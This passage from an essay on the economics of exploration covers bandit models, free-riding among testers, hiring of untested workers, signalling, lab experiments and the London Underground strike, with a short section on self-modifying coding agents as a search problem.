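(−2 + 0.3 × 12 × δ/(1 − δ))/(1 + 0.3 × δ/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.9 this is 8.2, well above 5, even though the apprenticeship itself pays −2. At δ = 0.5 it is only 1.2. The worker should take the apprenticeship if δ is above 0.77.

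Patience matters more when the worker must get through several such years before learning what the new job pays. A worker with δ = 0.9 should accept at most two of these years, one with δ = 0.95 at most five, and one with δ = 0.99 at most 26.

Researchers call problems of this kind branching bandits. When the player uses an arm, it disappears and is replaced by new arms, which may also branch. Gideon Weiss studied the problem in 1988, and Godfrey Keller and Alison Oldale proved in 2003 that the Gittins index rule is optimal in their version of it. Greminger (2021) explains in *Optimal Search and Discovery* that an index works here, though it fails for linked oil wells, because using an arm reveals information only about the new arms it produces. Finishing the apprenticeship, for example, teaches the worker nothing about jobs it doesn't lead to.

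*Searching for “Arms”* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2024) applies the same idea to someone who can look for options that are not yet on the list. In each period, the person either uses a known option or searches at a cost, which brings in a random set of new ones. Search has its own index, defined like the Gittins index except that the payoffs include the cost of searching and whatever the person earns from the new options, including those found in later searches. Calculating it therefore means choosing how to use the new options as well as when to stop. The best time to stop in this calculation is when the indexes of search and all the new options have fallen to the index that search had at the start. Fershtman and Pavan prove that the person should search whenever the search index is at least as high as that of every known option.

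A person never needs to go back to an option that was available when they last searched, as long as the prospects of search stay the same or improve. They may return to an old option later if the prospects get worse, as when the best places to look run out. In that case, they can decide whether to search by treating it as their last chance to search.

Making one type of option better can reduce its use. Suppose a recruiter lowers the standard for candidates from a minority group to hire more of them. This makes the minority candidates already found more attractive, but also makes searching more attractive, because a search may bring in others from the same group. The recruiter may then look for someone new instead of giving another interview to a minority candidate whose early ones went badly. Fershtman and Pavan show that the policy can lower the chance that a minority candidate gets the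 job, though not when one interview reveals everything about a candidate.

Greminger studies a shopper who doesn't know about every product. The shopper can buy a product, inspect one in detail, or pay to discover more. Discovery gives only a rough idea of a product, like an entry in an online list. If the shopper's beliefs about undiscovered products stay the same, each action has a reservation price, and the shopper should always choose the action with the highest one.

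For example, suppose it costs 2 to discover a phone and 5 to inspect it. One phone in five looks promising, and half of those turn out to be worth 100. The others are worthless. The reservation price of discovery, z, makes the cost of discovering a phone equal to the expected gain from inspecting it when it looks promising:

2 = 0.2 × (0.5 × (100 − z) − 5).

This gives z = 70. A shopper who already has a phone worth 60 should keep looking, even though an undiscovered phone is worth only 10 on average and four out of five are not worth inspecting. If the shopper couldn't tell from the list which phones were promising, they would have to inspect all of them, and the reservation price would fall to 30.

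Greminger also compares making products easier for shoppers to discover with making them easier to inspect. When shoppers discover products one at a time and the market is large enough, they gain more from easier discovery.

### Weak programs with strong successors

Computer scientists face the same problem when they search for better programs by modifying existing ones, because a program that performs poorly may be a necessary step towards one that performs well. In the late 2000s, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and keeps programs that behave differently from earlier ones. It did well in mazes where heading straight for the exit leads to a dead end.

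Recent systems apply this idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such an agent rewrite its own code. In each round, the system picks an earlier version from an archive, and that version analyzes its own failures and produces a modified copy. The system keeps any copy that can still edit code in the archive, even if the copy scores lower than its parent. The system is more likely to pick versions with high scores and few successors, but it can pick any version in the archive.

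After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench) stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of 200 SWE-bench problems, the original agent solved 19% with the new model and the improved one solved 59.5%.

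They ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements could not help produce further ones. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. The other had no archive, and the system always modified the latest version that could still edit code. One bad modification then made later progress harder. The full system did better than both controls on both tests.

An archive lets the system return to earlier versions, like a searcher who can always go back to an earlier find. A bad modification then wastes only the attempt, so the system can risk modifications that will probably fail. The control without an archive removes that freedom because it builds on the latest version even when an earlier one was better. Neither control always builds on the best version so far, so the comparison shows the value of being able to go back more clearly than the value of keeping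 weak versions. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system to also rewrite its procedure for making modifications, includes a similar control in which each new agent replaces the one before.

The history of the winning agent gives more direct evidence for keeping weak versions. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. But one or both of these drops may be noise. Zhang and colleagues used a sample of 60 problems for most versions that passed a first check. On a sample that size, the score of a version that can solve 40% of problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

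That first check is done in stages. Every new version tries ten problems, and only those that can still edit code go on to the larger set. On SWE-bench, a version gets a full test on 200 problems only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two. This saves a lot of money, since a single run takes about two weeks. But scores on a few problems are better for judging how strong a version is now than how strong its successors will be.

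Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's test score may not match its potential for further improvement, so they rate each version by the scores of its descendants. Suppose one version solves 40% of problems and its three successors solve 35%, 36% and 38%, while another solves 30% and its successors solve 40%, 45% and 50%. A search guided by each version's own score would modify the first version again, but a search guided by descendants' scores would go back to the second.

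This rating includes what a step leads to, as the index of an apprenticeship does, but it is estimated from past results instead of calculated from known odds. A new version has no descendants, so its potential is mostly a guess. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system therefore uses Thompson sampling on the success rates of whole lineages. A lineage with few results has a very uncertain success rate, so the system sometimes tries it even if its results so far are poor. Thompson sampling passes over actions that are useful only for what they reveal, but it can choose a weak version here because the success rate it samples includes the version's descendants.

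A weak version can also help improve other versions by serving as a comparison, even if it never produces a strong successor. In most of these systems, an agent decides how to change itself by looking at one of its attempts at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that compares results across tasks and lineages before making a change, to work out which inherited features help.

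## When other testers and those being tested respond

People can often learn from a test they did not pay for. When one health authority tries a new drug, the others can read the results, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Economists call this free-riding. It is a particular problem for unpromising options, because whoever tests them bears the loss while much of the benefit may go to others.

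In the full model by Keller and colleagues, whose single-tester cutoff appeared earlier, N testers each divide their time between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is either good for all testers or bad for all, and everyone sees every result. As before, s is the safe payoff, g is the average payoff of a good risky option, and μ is the discount rate r divided by the success rate λ.

If the testers act as a team, the calculation for a single tester carries over, except that a success now benefits all N of them. The team should therefore stop when

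s − pg = Npλ(g − s)/r,

which gives the cutoff belief

p* = μs/((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

A team of N testers has the same cutoff as a single tester with 1/N the discount rate. With s = 1, g = 3 and μ = 1, the cutoff is 20% for one tester and 7.7% for a team of five.

Testers who decide for themselves give up much sooner than a team would, because each bears the full cost of its own trials but counts only its own share of the benefit. Keller and colleagues looked for equilibria, which are sets of plans in which no tester could do better by changing only its own plan. If plans depend only on the current belief and everyone follows the same plan, there is only one equilibrium, in which all five testers stop at a belief of 20%, as a lone tester would. Starting from a belief of 30%, a team of five would miss a good option 19% of the time, and five independent testers 58% of the time.

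The independent testers are also slow. Each spends only 31% of its time on the risky option at a belief of 30%, and only 3% at a belief of 25%. A sixth tester would not help, because the others would cut back just enough to leave everyone's payoff unchanged.

Taking turns speeds up the trials. But if the testers swap roles a limited number of times, whoever tests last has no reason to go on below 20%. They can get close to the team's cutoff only by swapping infinitely often, with shorter and shorter turns, so that nobody is ever last. This requires being able to switch at any instant, so it has no equivalent when testers act at fixed intervals, as Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*.

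### Encouraging others to join in

Other testers can also be a reason to test more. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, showed that a tester may do more now to get other people to run their trials sooner, so that it can learn from them. This is known as the encouragement effect.

The effect requires that one tester's trials make the others more likely to test in future, and that their future trials be useful to the first tester. The second condition fails in the model of Keller and colleagues. A tester can bring the others back to testing only by having a success, but a single success proves that the option is good, so the successful tester has nothing left to learn from them.

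Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, changed one assumption by letting a bad option produce successes too, but less often. A success then makes everyone more optimistic but doesn't prove that the option is good. They proved that in every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on beliefs, at least one tester continues past the point where a lone tester would give up. Testers still free-ride, so they test less than they would as a team.

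### Punishing free-riders

Plans that depend only on the current belief rule out rewards and punishments. Hörner and colleagues let testers respond to past behaviour as well. If a tester fails to do its share, the others can stop testing and leave it to learn alone.

How well the threat works depends on how news arrives. If results fluctuate continuously, like daily sales figures, each one changes beliefs only slightly. Continuing alone would then not be worthwhile for a free-rider near the team's cutoff, so the threat is fully effective. Hörner and colleagues proved that the testers can get as close as they like to the team's plan if they make decisions often enough.

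When news comes in large jumps, the threat is weaker, because after a success even an abandoned tester would keep testing. In one of their examples, five testers consider an option that succeeds five times as often if it is good as if it is bad. A lone tester would stop when the believed probability that the option is good fell to 45%, and a team would stop at 27%. Testers who rely on threats can at best keep going until it falls to 40%.

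If one success proves that the option is good, as in the model of Keller and colleagues, threats cannot lower the cutoff, but they can still make everyone test at full speed until the belief reaches the cutoff. The table applies this to the earlier example, starting from a belief of 30%. The last column gives each tester's prospects as an equivalent payoff per unit of time, where the safe option yields 1.

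| Testers | Belief at which testing stops | Chance of missing a good option | Value to each tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 20% | 58% | 1.10 |
| Five, free-riding | 20% | 58% | 1.12 |
| Five, punishing free-riders | 20% | 58% | 1.21 |
| Five, acting as a team | 7.7% | 19% | 1.32 |

By using threats, testers can recover almost half of what they lose to free-riding. Hörner and colleagues compare this result to the finding that cooperation is possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The result shows what testers could sustain, but they might still end up in a worse equilibrium.

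### Keeping results private

Testers may also test more if they can see each other's choices but not each other's results. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, studied two testers who take turns choosing whether to use a risky option. A tester who keeps using it might have had a success, so the other becomes more optimistic and continues too. Each therefore has a reason to keep testing after a failure, since doing so may persuade the other to run more trials.

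Suppose a trial costs 1, and a good option has a one-in-five chance per trial of paying 15. The testers start with a 30% belief that the option is good. Each tester chooses once per round, and δ is 0.9 per round. A first trial then loses 0.1 on average. If every trial fails, a team would run seven before giving up, while two independent testers with public results would run four in total. Renault and colleagues show that with private results, any equilibrium without randomizing has at least as many trials as the team would run and at most twice as many, so between seven and 14 here.

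Privacy can therefore lead to too much testing instead of too little, but the testers do not mislead each other forever. As each tester realizes that the other would continue whatever happened, it stops treating the other's persistence as evidence and gives more weight to its own failures.

Communication can sometimes lead testers to run the right number of tests. In an earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) let testers with private results send each other messages that cost nothing and cannot be checked. If the testers start out optimistic enough and a good option does not succeed too often, they can follow the plan that is best for them as a team. When results are public, even a mediator cannot get them to test beyond the point where a single tester would stop.

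### Trying unknown workers

Employers face a similar problem when they consider hiring someone with no track record. The employer pays for the trial, but if the worker turns out to be excellent, rivals can see it too and offer higher pay.

Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, modelled an industry where firms can discover a worker's talent only on the job, and it then becomes public knowledge. Workers cannot pay for their own trial or commit to staying at low pay afterwards. Firms therefore compete too hard for experienced workers and try too few new ones, and the industry fills with mediocre workers.

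A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a worker's output per period is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, one period reveals it, and a career lasts 16 periods. A novice produces 50 on average. To get the highest average output, the industry should keep only workers whose output is at least A, where

A − 50 = 15 × E[max(output − A, 0)].

The left side is what the industry loses this period by replacing a worker of quality A with a novice. The right side is what it can expect to gain over the novice's remaining 15 periods. The solution is A = 80, because a novice has a 20% chance of beating 80, and those who do beat it by 10 on average. That is worth 30 over 15 periods, which equals the loss this period. This threshold is the novice's Gittins index without discounting. It falls to 74 if δ is 0.9 and to 59 if δ is 0.5.

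A firm that expects to lose any successful novice to a rival ignores those 15 periods. It compares workers on this period's output alone and keeps anyone who produces more than 50.

| | Best for the industry | Firms acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output that keeps a worker employed | 80 | 50 |
| Average output | 80 | 72 |
| Share of jobs held by novices | 25% | 12% |
| Extra pay for a worker who produces 100 | 20 | 50 |

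The last row gives the premium over the lowest-paid experienced worker. Star workers earn more when firms act alone, because the firms' alternative is a weaker worker. A novice who could afford it would give up 30 in the first period for the chance of becoming a star, and that would be enough to correct the problem.

Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, looked for such mediocre workers in four decades of football performance data. About 40% of the experienced people that clubs hired were below the threshold that would maximize average ability in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by 0.1 standard deviations. But more than a fifth of experienced hires, or around half of the mediocre ones, were worse even than the average recent novice. Terviö's model does not explain these hires, because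 even a club that cared only about the present would have done better with a novice. They must have some other cause, such as poor judgement or excessive caution.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested the theory by paying for the trials herself. She hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and posted public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, as did getting a more detailed evaluation.

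A job could help workers by teaching them something, but workers with detailed evaluations and workers with coarse ones had all done a job, so the difference between the two groups points to the value of information. Under what Pallais considers plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, which suggests that employers had been leaving some good workers unemployed. Those benefits went largely to the workers and not to whoever first hired them, so an ordinary employer would have had little reason to do the same.

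Novices could compensate employers by working cheaply at first, but few do. In *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) surveyed freelancers and found two likely reasons. Novices think employers will take a low price as a sign of poor work, and they are unsure of their own ability.

### When the employer keeps the gain

In the 1990s, the economist Edward Lazear reached a more favourable conclusion about risky hires. He argued that an employer may prefer a risky worker to a safe one with the same average output, because it can keep the risky worker if they perform well and dismiss them if they do not. This holds only if the employer has some advantage over its rivals, such as knowing more about the worker's performance.

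Suppose a safe worker produces 50 per period, while a risky one is equally likely to produce 90 or nothing. Each is paid 40 per period, and the employer plans for two periods. The risky worker's expected first-period profit is 5, compared with 10 for the safe worker. But there is an even chance that the risky worker proves productive, in which case the employer can keep them and make 50 in the second period. Otherwise it can hire a safe worker and make 10. The risky hire is worthwhile if the expected second-period gain, 0.5 × 40δ, is more than the 5 lost in the first period, so the discount factor δ must be above one quarter.

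If rivals can see the result and bid the good worker's wage up to 80, the extra profit disappears, and the employer should hire the safe worker however patient it is. If the employer keeps a share k of the extra profit, it should hire the risky worker only if δk exceeds one quarter. At δ = 0.9, it needs to keep at least 28%. Lazear and Terviö therefore differ mainly in how much of the gain they expect the first employer to keep.

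### When good options stop signalling

So far, the options have been passive. But job applicants study for qualifications and suppliers pay for advertising, partly to persuade someone to try them. In the standard economic theory of signalling, these signals are informative because they take less effort or money for good candidates, called high types, than for poor ones, called low types.

He adds a signal of this kind to the model of catalytic exploration. The challenger knows its own quality and decides how much to spend on a signal. The tester sees the signal and decides whether to pay c for a test, which reveals everything. If the tester would reject a known low type, high types can separate themselves by spending just enough that low types would not copy them.

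Now suppose the tester is so unsure of the status quo that even a known low type is worth testing. The tester will then test everyone, so a signal achieves nothing and high types stop paying for it. This happens when

δV_L > c,

where V_L is the value of testing a known low type, given by the catalytic formula with the low type's own quality gap.

The same condition appears in the paper as catalytic value > c/δ − switching value of the low type, where the catalytic value is that of an average challenger. By the paper's definitions, the low type's switching value is negative because a known low type is worse than the average, so the threshold is higher than c/δ.

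For example, suppose the status quo is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. High types are worth 8, low types are worth 2, and a test costs 1. Testing a low type is worth 1.20 before discounting. At δ = 0.8 its present value is 0.96, less than the cost of the test, so the tester waits for a signal. At δ = 0.9 it is 1.08, so the tester tests everyone and signalling collapses.

Starting from δ = 0.8, a small change is also enough to make signalling collapse. This happens if the cost of a test falls below 0.96, if testers become more patient, with δ above 0.83, or if low types are worth at least 2.2. Each of these changes makes an unsignalled test more attractive. The collapse is sudden because high types go from incurring the full cost of the signal to incurring none.

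With many levels of quality instead of two, He argues that the collapse is gradual. Challengers below a cutoff quality do not signal and the tester ignores them, while better ones signal and get a test. As doubt about the status quo grows, the cutoff falls until it is below the quality of the worst challenger. In the paper, each challenger above the cutoff sends a different signal. But the tester only decides whether to test, so these challengers could all send the cheapest signal that gets them a test.

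The result also depends on the test revealing quality exactly. If the test were noisy, a high type might still pay for a signal to influence the tester's final choice.

### Does the collapse do any harm?

He describes the effect on welfare as ambiguous and says that high types lose because they can no longer stand out. Under the paper's own payoffs, however, high types gain from the collapse, because they still get a test, win just as often, and no longer pay for a signal. Low types gain a chance of being chosen.

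The paper gives the total change in welfare as

pψ + (1 − p)(δV_L − c),

where p is the share of high types and ψ is what each of them spends on the signal. The first term is the saving on signals, which is positive. The second is the tester's net gain from testing low types, and it is also positive, because signalling collapses only when δV_L is greater than c. If half of all challengers are high types and a signal costs each of them 1, welfare at δ = 0.9 rises by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54 per challenger.

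Any harm must therefore come from costs the formula leaves out. A separate section of the paper considers one such cost, E, which is the time a test can waste for those being tested. For example, an employer may interview someone who only wants to find out what they are worth. The tester ignores E and tests whenever δ times the value of the test is at least c, but society gains only if that product is at least c + δE. The paper proposes closing this gap with a tax of δE on each test, for example through application fees.

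By the same reasoning, cheaper tests can do harm. People who start testing only because the cost has fallen slightly gain almost nothing by doing so, but each imposes the full cost E on someone else.

However, the tax can bring signalling back. Suppose E is 0.5 in the example, so the tax is 0.45. A test of a low type now costs the tester 1.45 but is worth only 1.08, so the tester again waits for a signal. Society saves 0.37 on each low type but loses 1 on each high type, a net loss of 0.32 per challenger. When signalling returns, the tax does more good than harm only if E is above 1.2. The paper notes that forcing disclosure about the status quo could revive signalling, but does not consider that the tax could too.

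The burden on those being tested is also easy to overstate. In the example, a low type has a 21% chance of being chosen and a high type 42%. A supplier might be glad to spend a day on a trial order with those odds. And an application fee would fall heavily on the novices in Terviö's model, who already cannot afford their own trial.

Some tests benefit other people, as Pallais's did, and should get a subsidy instead. He suggests paying it only when the tester switches, and setting it at the benefit to others divided by the chance of switching. But this would also change the tester's decision after the test. In the earlier case, the challenger is known to be 5 worse than the average status quo, and σ is 10. If a test is worth 1 to other people, the subsidy would be 3.2 and would raise the chance of switching from 31% to 43%. When the subsidy causes a switch, the tester ends up with an option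 that is worse for them. Paying for the test itself, whatever its result, would avoid this.

### Paying someone else to test

In many organizations, the person who runs the test works for the person who benefits from it. An employee who tries an unpromising method will probably fail at first, so pay linked to results can make trying it too risky. Using a 2011 model based on a bandit problem, the economist Gustavo Manso found that the best contracts for encouraging innovation tolerate early failure, and sometimes even reward it, while paying well for later success.

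Suppose an employee works for two periods, and the usual method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 35% chance of being good, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. The new method is less likely to succeed in the first period. But an employee who tries it, and goes back to the usual method if it fails, can expect 0.35 successes in the first period and 0.675 in the second. The total of 1.025 is slightly more than the 1 success expected from using the usual method in both periods.

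If the company dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the employee can expect only 0.70 successes from trying the new method, compared with 0.75 from the usual one. The threat of dismissal therefore discourages a test that the company would want.

Impatience can have the same effect even when the job is secure. With a fixed bonus for each success, an employee whose δ is 0.8 prefers the usual method, by 0.90 to 0.89, while a company whose δ is 0.9 prefers the new one, by 0.96 to 0.95. If the company pays a bonus only for success in the second period, the employee also prefers to try the new method, however impatient they are, because trying it raises the chance of the bonus from 50% to 67.5%.

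The late bonus also has to be large enough to make trying worth the effort. An employee who does nothing in the first period and then uses the usual method still has a 50% chance of getting the bonus. If the first period's work costs the employee 5 and δ is 0.8, the bonus must be at least 36.

Rewarding early failure directly is riskier. The new method fails in the first period 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method, so a failure is some evidence that the employee experimented. But an employee who does nothing always fails. The company should therefore pay for failure only if it has another way to tell whether the employee made an effort.

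## How people and organisations choose what to test

Economists and psychologists have tested some of the predicted thresholds directly. In a laboratory, they can vary the odds, the payoffs and the number of choices remaining, and see how each changes what people do. Outside the laboratory, they usually have to compare people or firms that differ in many ways at once. The predicted effect of patience has therefore had fairly good causal tests, while most of the evidence on search costs and uncertainty also fits other explanations.

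### More choices ahead, more exploration

A tester with many choices ahead should be more willing to try an option that looks worse but is less familiar. Robert Wilson and co-authors tested this in 2014 with the Horizon Task. Thirty-one students at Princeton University each played 320 short games with two slot machines. One machine always gave more points on average, but individual payouts varied with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, and in some games the student had to play one machine three times and the other once. The student then had either one or six free choices, and knew how many.

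There is no reason to explore when only one choice is left. When students had six choices left, they chose the less familiar machine first about half the time, even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 favoured the less familiar machine more strongly when they had six choices left than when they had one. The same students played both kinds of game in mixed order, so the number of choices left caused the difference.

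If anything, the students explored too much. Suppose a student knows only the payments seen so far and plans to try the less familiar machine once more before settling on one. The student gives up the gap between the machines' average payments on that choice, but may choose better in the five that follow. The extra try is worthwhile only if the gap is less than about 4 points. Wilson and co-authors also found that the students valued information more than they would have under the best plan.

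Of the 30 students, 28 also chose more erratically in long games. Psychologists call this random exploration, and the preference for less familiar options directed exploration. The best plan contains no randomness, so someone who picks a poor option through random exploration has tested it only by accident.

*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (2022) repeated the comparison in a game with more options and found large effects. Given more choices, people picked the best-looking option less often and less familiar ones more often, and they also picked options they had reason to think were poor. In a more lifelike experiment, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between styles of music and report how much they enjoyed each choice. When the styles were unfamiliar, people passed over the one they were predicted to enjoy most in 62% of choices,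 compared with 45% when the styles were familiar. These figures depend on a statistical model of each person's tastes, which has to separate curiosity from boredom.

### Are impatient people less curious?

The length of a game is only a stand-in for patience. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured patience separately. They gave 82 students at the University of Arizona the Horizon Task and a questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Students who discounted future money more heavily showed less directed exploration (correlation −0.30).

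The details of that result don't fit the theory, although the overall result appears to support it. Directed exploration is measured as how much more often students choose the less familiar machine in long games than in short ones. In theory, impatience should lower exploration in long games and make no difference in short games, where only one choice is left. But impatience had no correlation with exploration in long games, and impatient students chose the less familiar machine more often in short ones. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people are also more attracted to risk, but they did not measure attitudes to risk.

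The two measures also cover very different lengths of time. The average student's discount rate was about 3% a day, so a reward delayed by one minute would lose only 0.002% of its value. Even a very impatient student therefore had no reason to explore less in a game that ended so soon. The correlation could show that impatience is a general trait, but it is a poor test of whether people use the right threshold. The horizon also had a weaker effect in this sample. Students chose the less familiar machine 51% of the time in short games and 55% in long ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

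### When people give up

A better test of patience varies the discount factor itself. Hudja and Woods (2024) did this in *Exploration versus exploitation*, using the single-tester version of the model by Keller and colleagues, in which a good option occasionally succeeds and a bad one never does. The game can end at any moment, and a higher chance of ending makes the future worth less.

People responded in the predicted direction when the experimenters changed the discount factor, the initial chance that the option was good, or the safe payoff. This is the most direct causal evidence that patience and the quality of the status quo affect testing. But people reacted too weakly to the initial odds and the safe payoff, and they typically explored less than is optimal in the model.

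It is uncertain why people give up early. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja found support for risk aversion as one cause. The later analysis by Hudja and Woods suggests that neither risk aversion nor the random ending is responsible, and that people may have mistaken beliefs about exploration.

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) used the same model with 100 people in Sydney, who each played six games in groups of two or three. A safe option paid 10 points a second. A risky option had an even chance of being good, and a good one paid 2,500 points once every 100 seconds on average. Games lasted two minutes on average. The cutoff belief for someone learning alone is 23%, which a player reaches after about two minutes of testing without a success.

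The next table shows why people might not find that cutoff by practice. It applies the model to the experiment's payoffs.

| Plan | Seconds of testing before giving up | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | 0 | 1,200 |
| Stop at a belief of 40% | 41 | 1,500 |
| Stop at 30% | 85 | 1,606 |
| Stop at 23% (best) | 119 | 1,621 |
| Stop at 15% | 173 | 1,604 |
| Never stop | No limit | 1,500 |

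A short-sighted player would stop at 40% and lose 7% of the best plan's value. A player who stopped at 30% would lose only 15 points. Hoelzemann and Klein paid one Australian dollar per 100 points, and only for one of the six games, so stopping at 30% would cost a player 15 cents, and only if that game was the one paid. Results vary so much from game to game that no player could have noticed the loss.

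In half the groups, each player's risky option was independent of the others', so each player had to learn alone. These players spent 82–84% of their time on the risky option before a success, close to the 82–85% that the best plan would have produced in the same games. But they tested too little when the belief was just above the cutoff, doing so 78% of the time instead of always. Below the cutoff, they should have stopped, but in the games that got that far they kept testing 66–76% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because only persistent players reached such low beliefs. The players could also see one another's results, and may have been influenced by a neighbour's luck.

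About four in five of these players' games still fitted a plan with a single stopping point. Hoelzemann and Klein cite an experiment by Gans, Knox and Croson in which the rule that best described people's choices was to switch after a fixed number of failures in a row. That is the right kind of rule in this model, because a player's belief about the option depends only on how long it has gone without a success. The rule leads to poor choices if people keep the same number when the odds or the safe payoff change, and the weak responses that Hudja and Woods found are consistent with people doing that.

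The review also describes Christopher Anderson's finding that people experiment less than they should but will pay more than they should for perfect information. They may undervalue a trial because they are certain of its cost but not of its benefit. Anderson attributed part of the behaviour to a dislike of unknown odds.

### Learning from other people's tests

In the other groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so each player could learn from the others' results. Players were randomly assigned to the two kinds of group, which makes the comparison causal.

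| | Options independent | Option shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing when the belief is just above the solo cutoff | 78% | 51% |
| Games that fit a single stopping point | 79–83% | 29–33% |
| Time with exactly one member testing | 8–20% | 50–63% |
| Average points, pairs | 1,031 | 1,236 |
| Average points, groups of three | 981 | 1,420 |

Players who shared an option tested less and earned more, as expected when players can use one another's results. They often left one member to test alone. In the model, testers take turns like this when their plans depend only on the current belief. If the players had followed the best plan that Hörner and colleagues found, in which everyone tests until the solo cutoff, the first three rows would show no such differences.

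Not all of the reduction was strategic. Early in the game, when the option looked so good that everyone should have tested it regardless of what others did, players who shared an option tested only 63–68% of the time, compared with 90–93% for those on their own. When free-riding began to make sense, the difference grew in pairs but not in groups of three.

### Commuters forced to try another route

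People in a laboratory know the odds and play for small sums. In February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days, and thousands of people had to test alternatives to their daily journey. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike.

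Commuters who had changed their journey during the strike were 5.7 percentage points less likely than others to make their usual journey afterwards. Larcom and colleagues also looked at people who had made exactly the same trip on all ten working days before the strike. In this group, those who had changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be travelling differently at the end of the study.

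People partly chose whether to change their journey, which weakens this comparison. Those with a good alternative nearby were probably more likely to use it both during the strike and later. A safer comparison is between commuters whose usual first or last station closed and those whose stations stayed open. It gives smaller effects of 0.9 percentage points for the usual journey and 2.6 for the share who switched. But it probably understates the true effect, because it counts people as unaffected if the strike closed only a station where they changed trains.

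Poor information seems to be part of why commuters had not found these routes before. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike generally had a larger effect on people whose stations were in badly distorted areas. The effect also appears to have been larger for commuters on slow lines. Larcom and colleagues suggest that the strike made these people realize how slow their usual train was, which would be a case of catalytic value. But a slow line also leaves more room for improvement, so the same result would appear if commuters had learned only about the alternatives.

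### Would earlier testing have paid?

A commuter who keeps a new route presumably likes it at least as much as the old one, but that doesn't prove that testing earlier would have been worthwhile. Most people who tried another route went back, so the gains of the few who switched have to outweigh what everyone lost by testing.

Larcom and colleagues tried to include both. Commuters who changed route during the strike later saved an average of about 20 seconds each way, including those who went back to their old route. If the saving lasted four years, it would be worth about £380. A commuter who knew this should have refused to test only if a single trial cost more than £380, which Larcom and colleagues considered implausible. They concluded that people test too little. In the abstract of the published version, they say more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

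The estimated saving of 20 seconds is open to doubt. If only one commuter in twenty switched and the rest saved nothing, the switchers must have saved more than six minutes each, on average, on a journey of about 32 minutes. The records cover only the time between ticket gates, so someone who gets off a stop early and walks the rest appears to save time even if the whole trip takes longer. The comparison based on closed stations gives a saving of only about 10 seconds.

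Testing can be worthwhile even when the possible saving is smaller. During the strike, a changed journey took 4.5 minutes longer than usual. Suppose a commuter makes two trial journeys, losing 4.5 minutes on each, and has a 2.6% chance of finding a better route. The table shows how much time that route must save to make up for the lost time on average, assuming 240 working days a year and a discount rate of 4%.

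| How long the commuter uses the new route | Saving needed each way |
|---|---|
| Six working days | 28 minutes |
| One year | 43 seconds |
| Four years | 12 seconds |

A commuter who expects to keep the same home and job for a few years should probably test other routes, even if most trials fail. But the records end six working days after the strike, so although some people were still using a different route by then, the records don't show whether they had switched for good. Larcom and colleagues found that some commuters were still alternating between routes before settling on one.

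The strike also meant that commuters whose stations were closed gave up nothing by trying another route, because they could not take their usual one. Some may have had a good reason not to test other routes in a normal week and still have benefited from a test they could not avoid. Others may have found a route that was no better than the old one and seen no reason to change back. Both groups would count as switchers, even though neither had made a mistake before the strike.

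Researchers have since studied German rail strikes and pandemic lockdowns in a similar way. The effect of learning is harder to isolate in lockdowns, because employers also bought equipment and changed their rules, so working from home improved as people became more familiar with it.

### Cheaper trials

When a test becomes cheaper, people should test options with lower chances of success. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) looked for this effect after Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, when new internet companies no longer had to buy their own servers. It compared industries where this made starting a company much cheaper with industries where it made little difference.

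In the first group, investors began making small initial investments in more start-ups and supervising them less. They funded younger and less experienced founders. More of these companies failed, but the successful ones gained more in value.

The threshold predicts a higher failure rate, and investors can be better off despite it. This evidence is closer to a causal test than a simple comparison over time is, but it depends on the assumption that the two groups of industries would otherwise have developed alike. Smartphones and online app stores arrived soon afterwards and affected many of the same companies.

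### Many small tests or a few large ones

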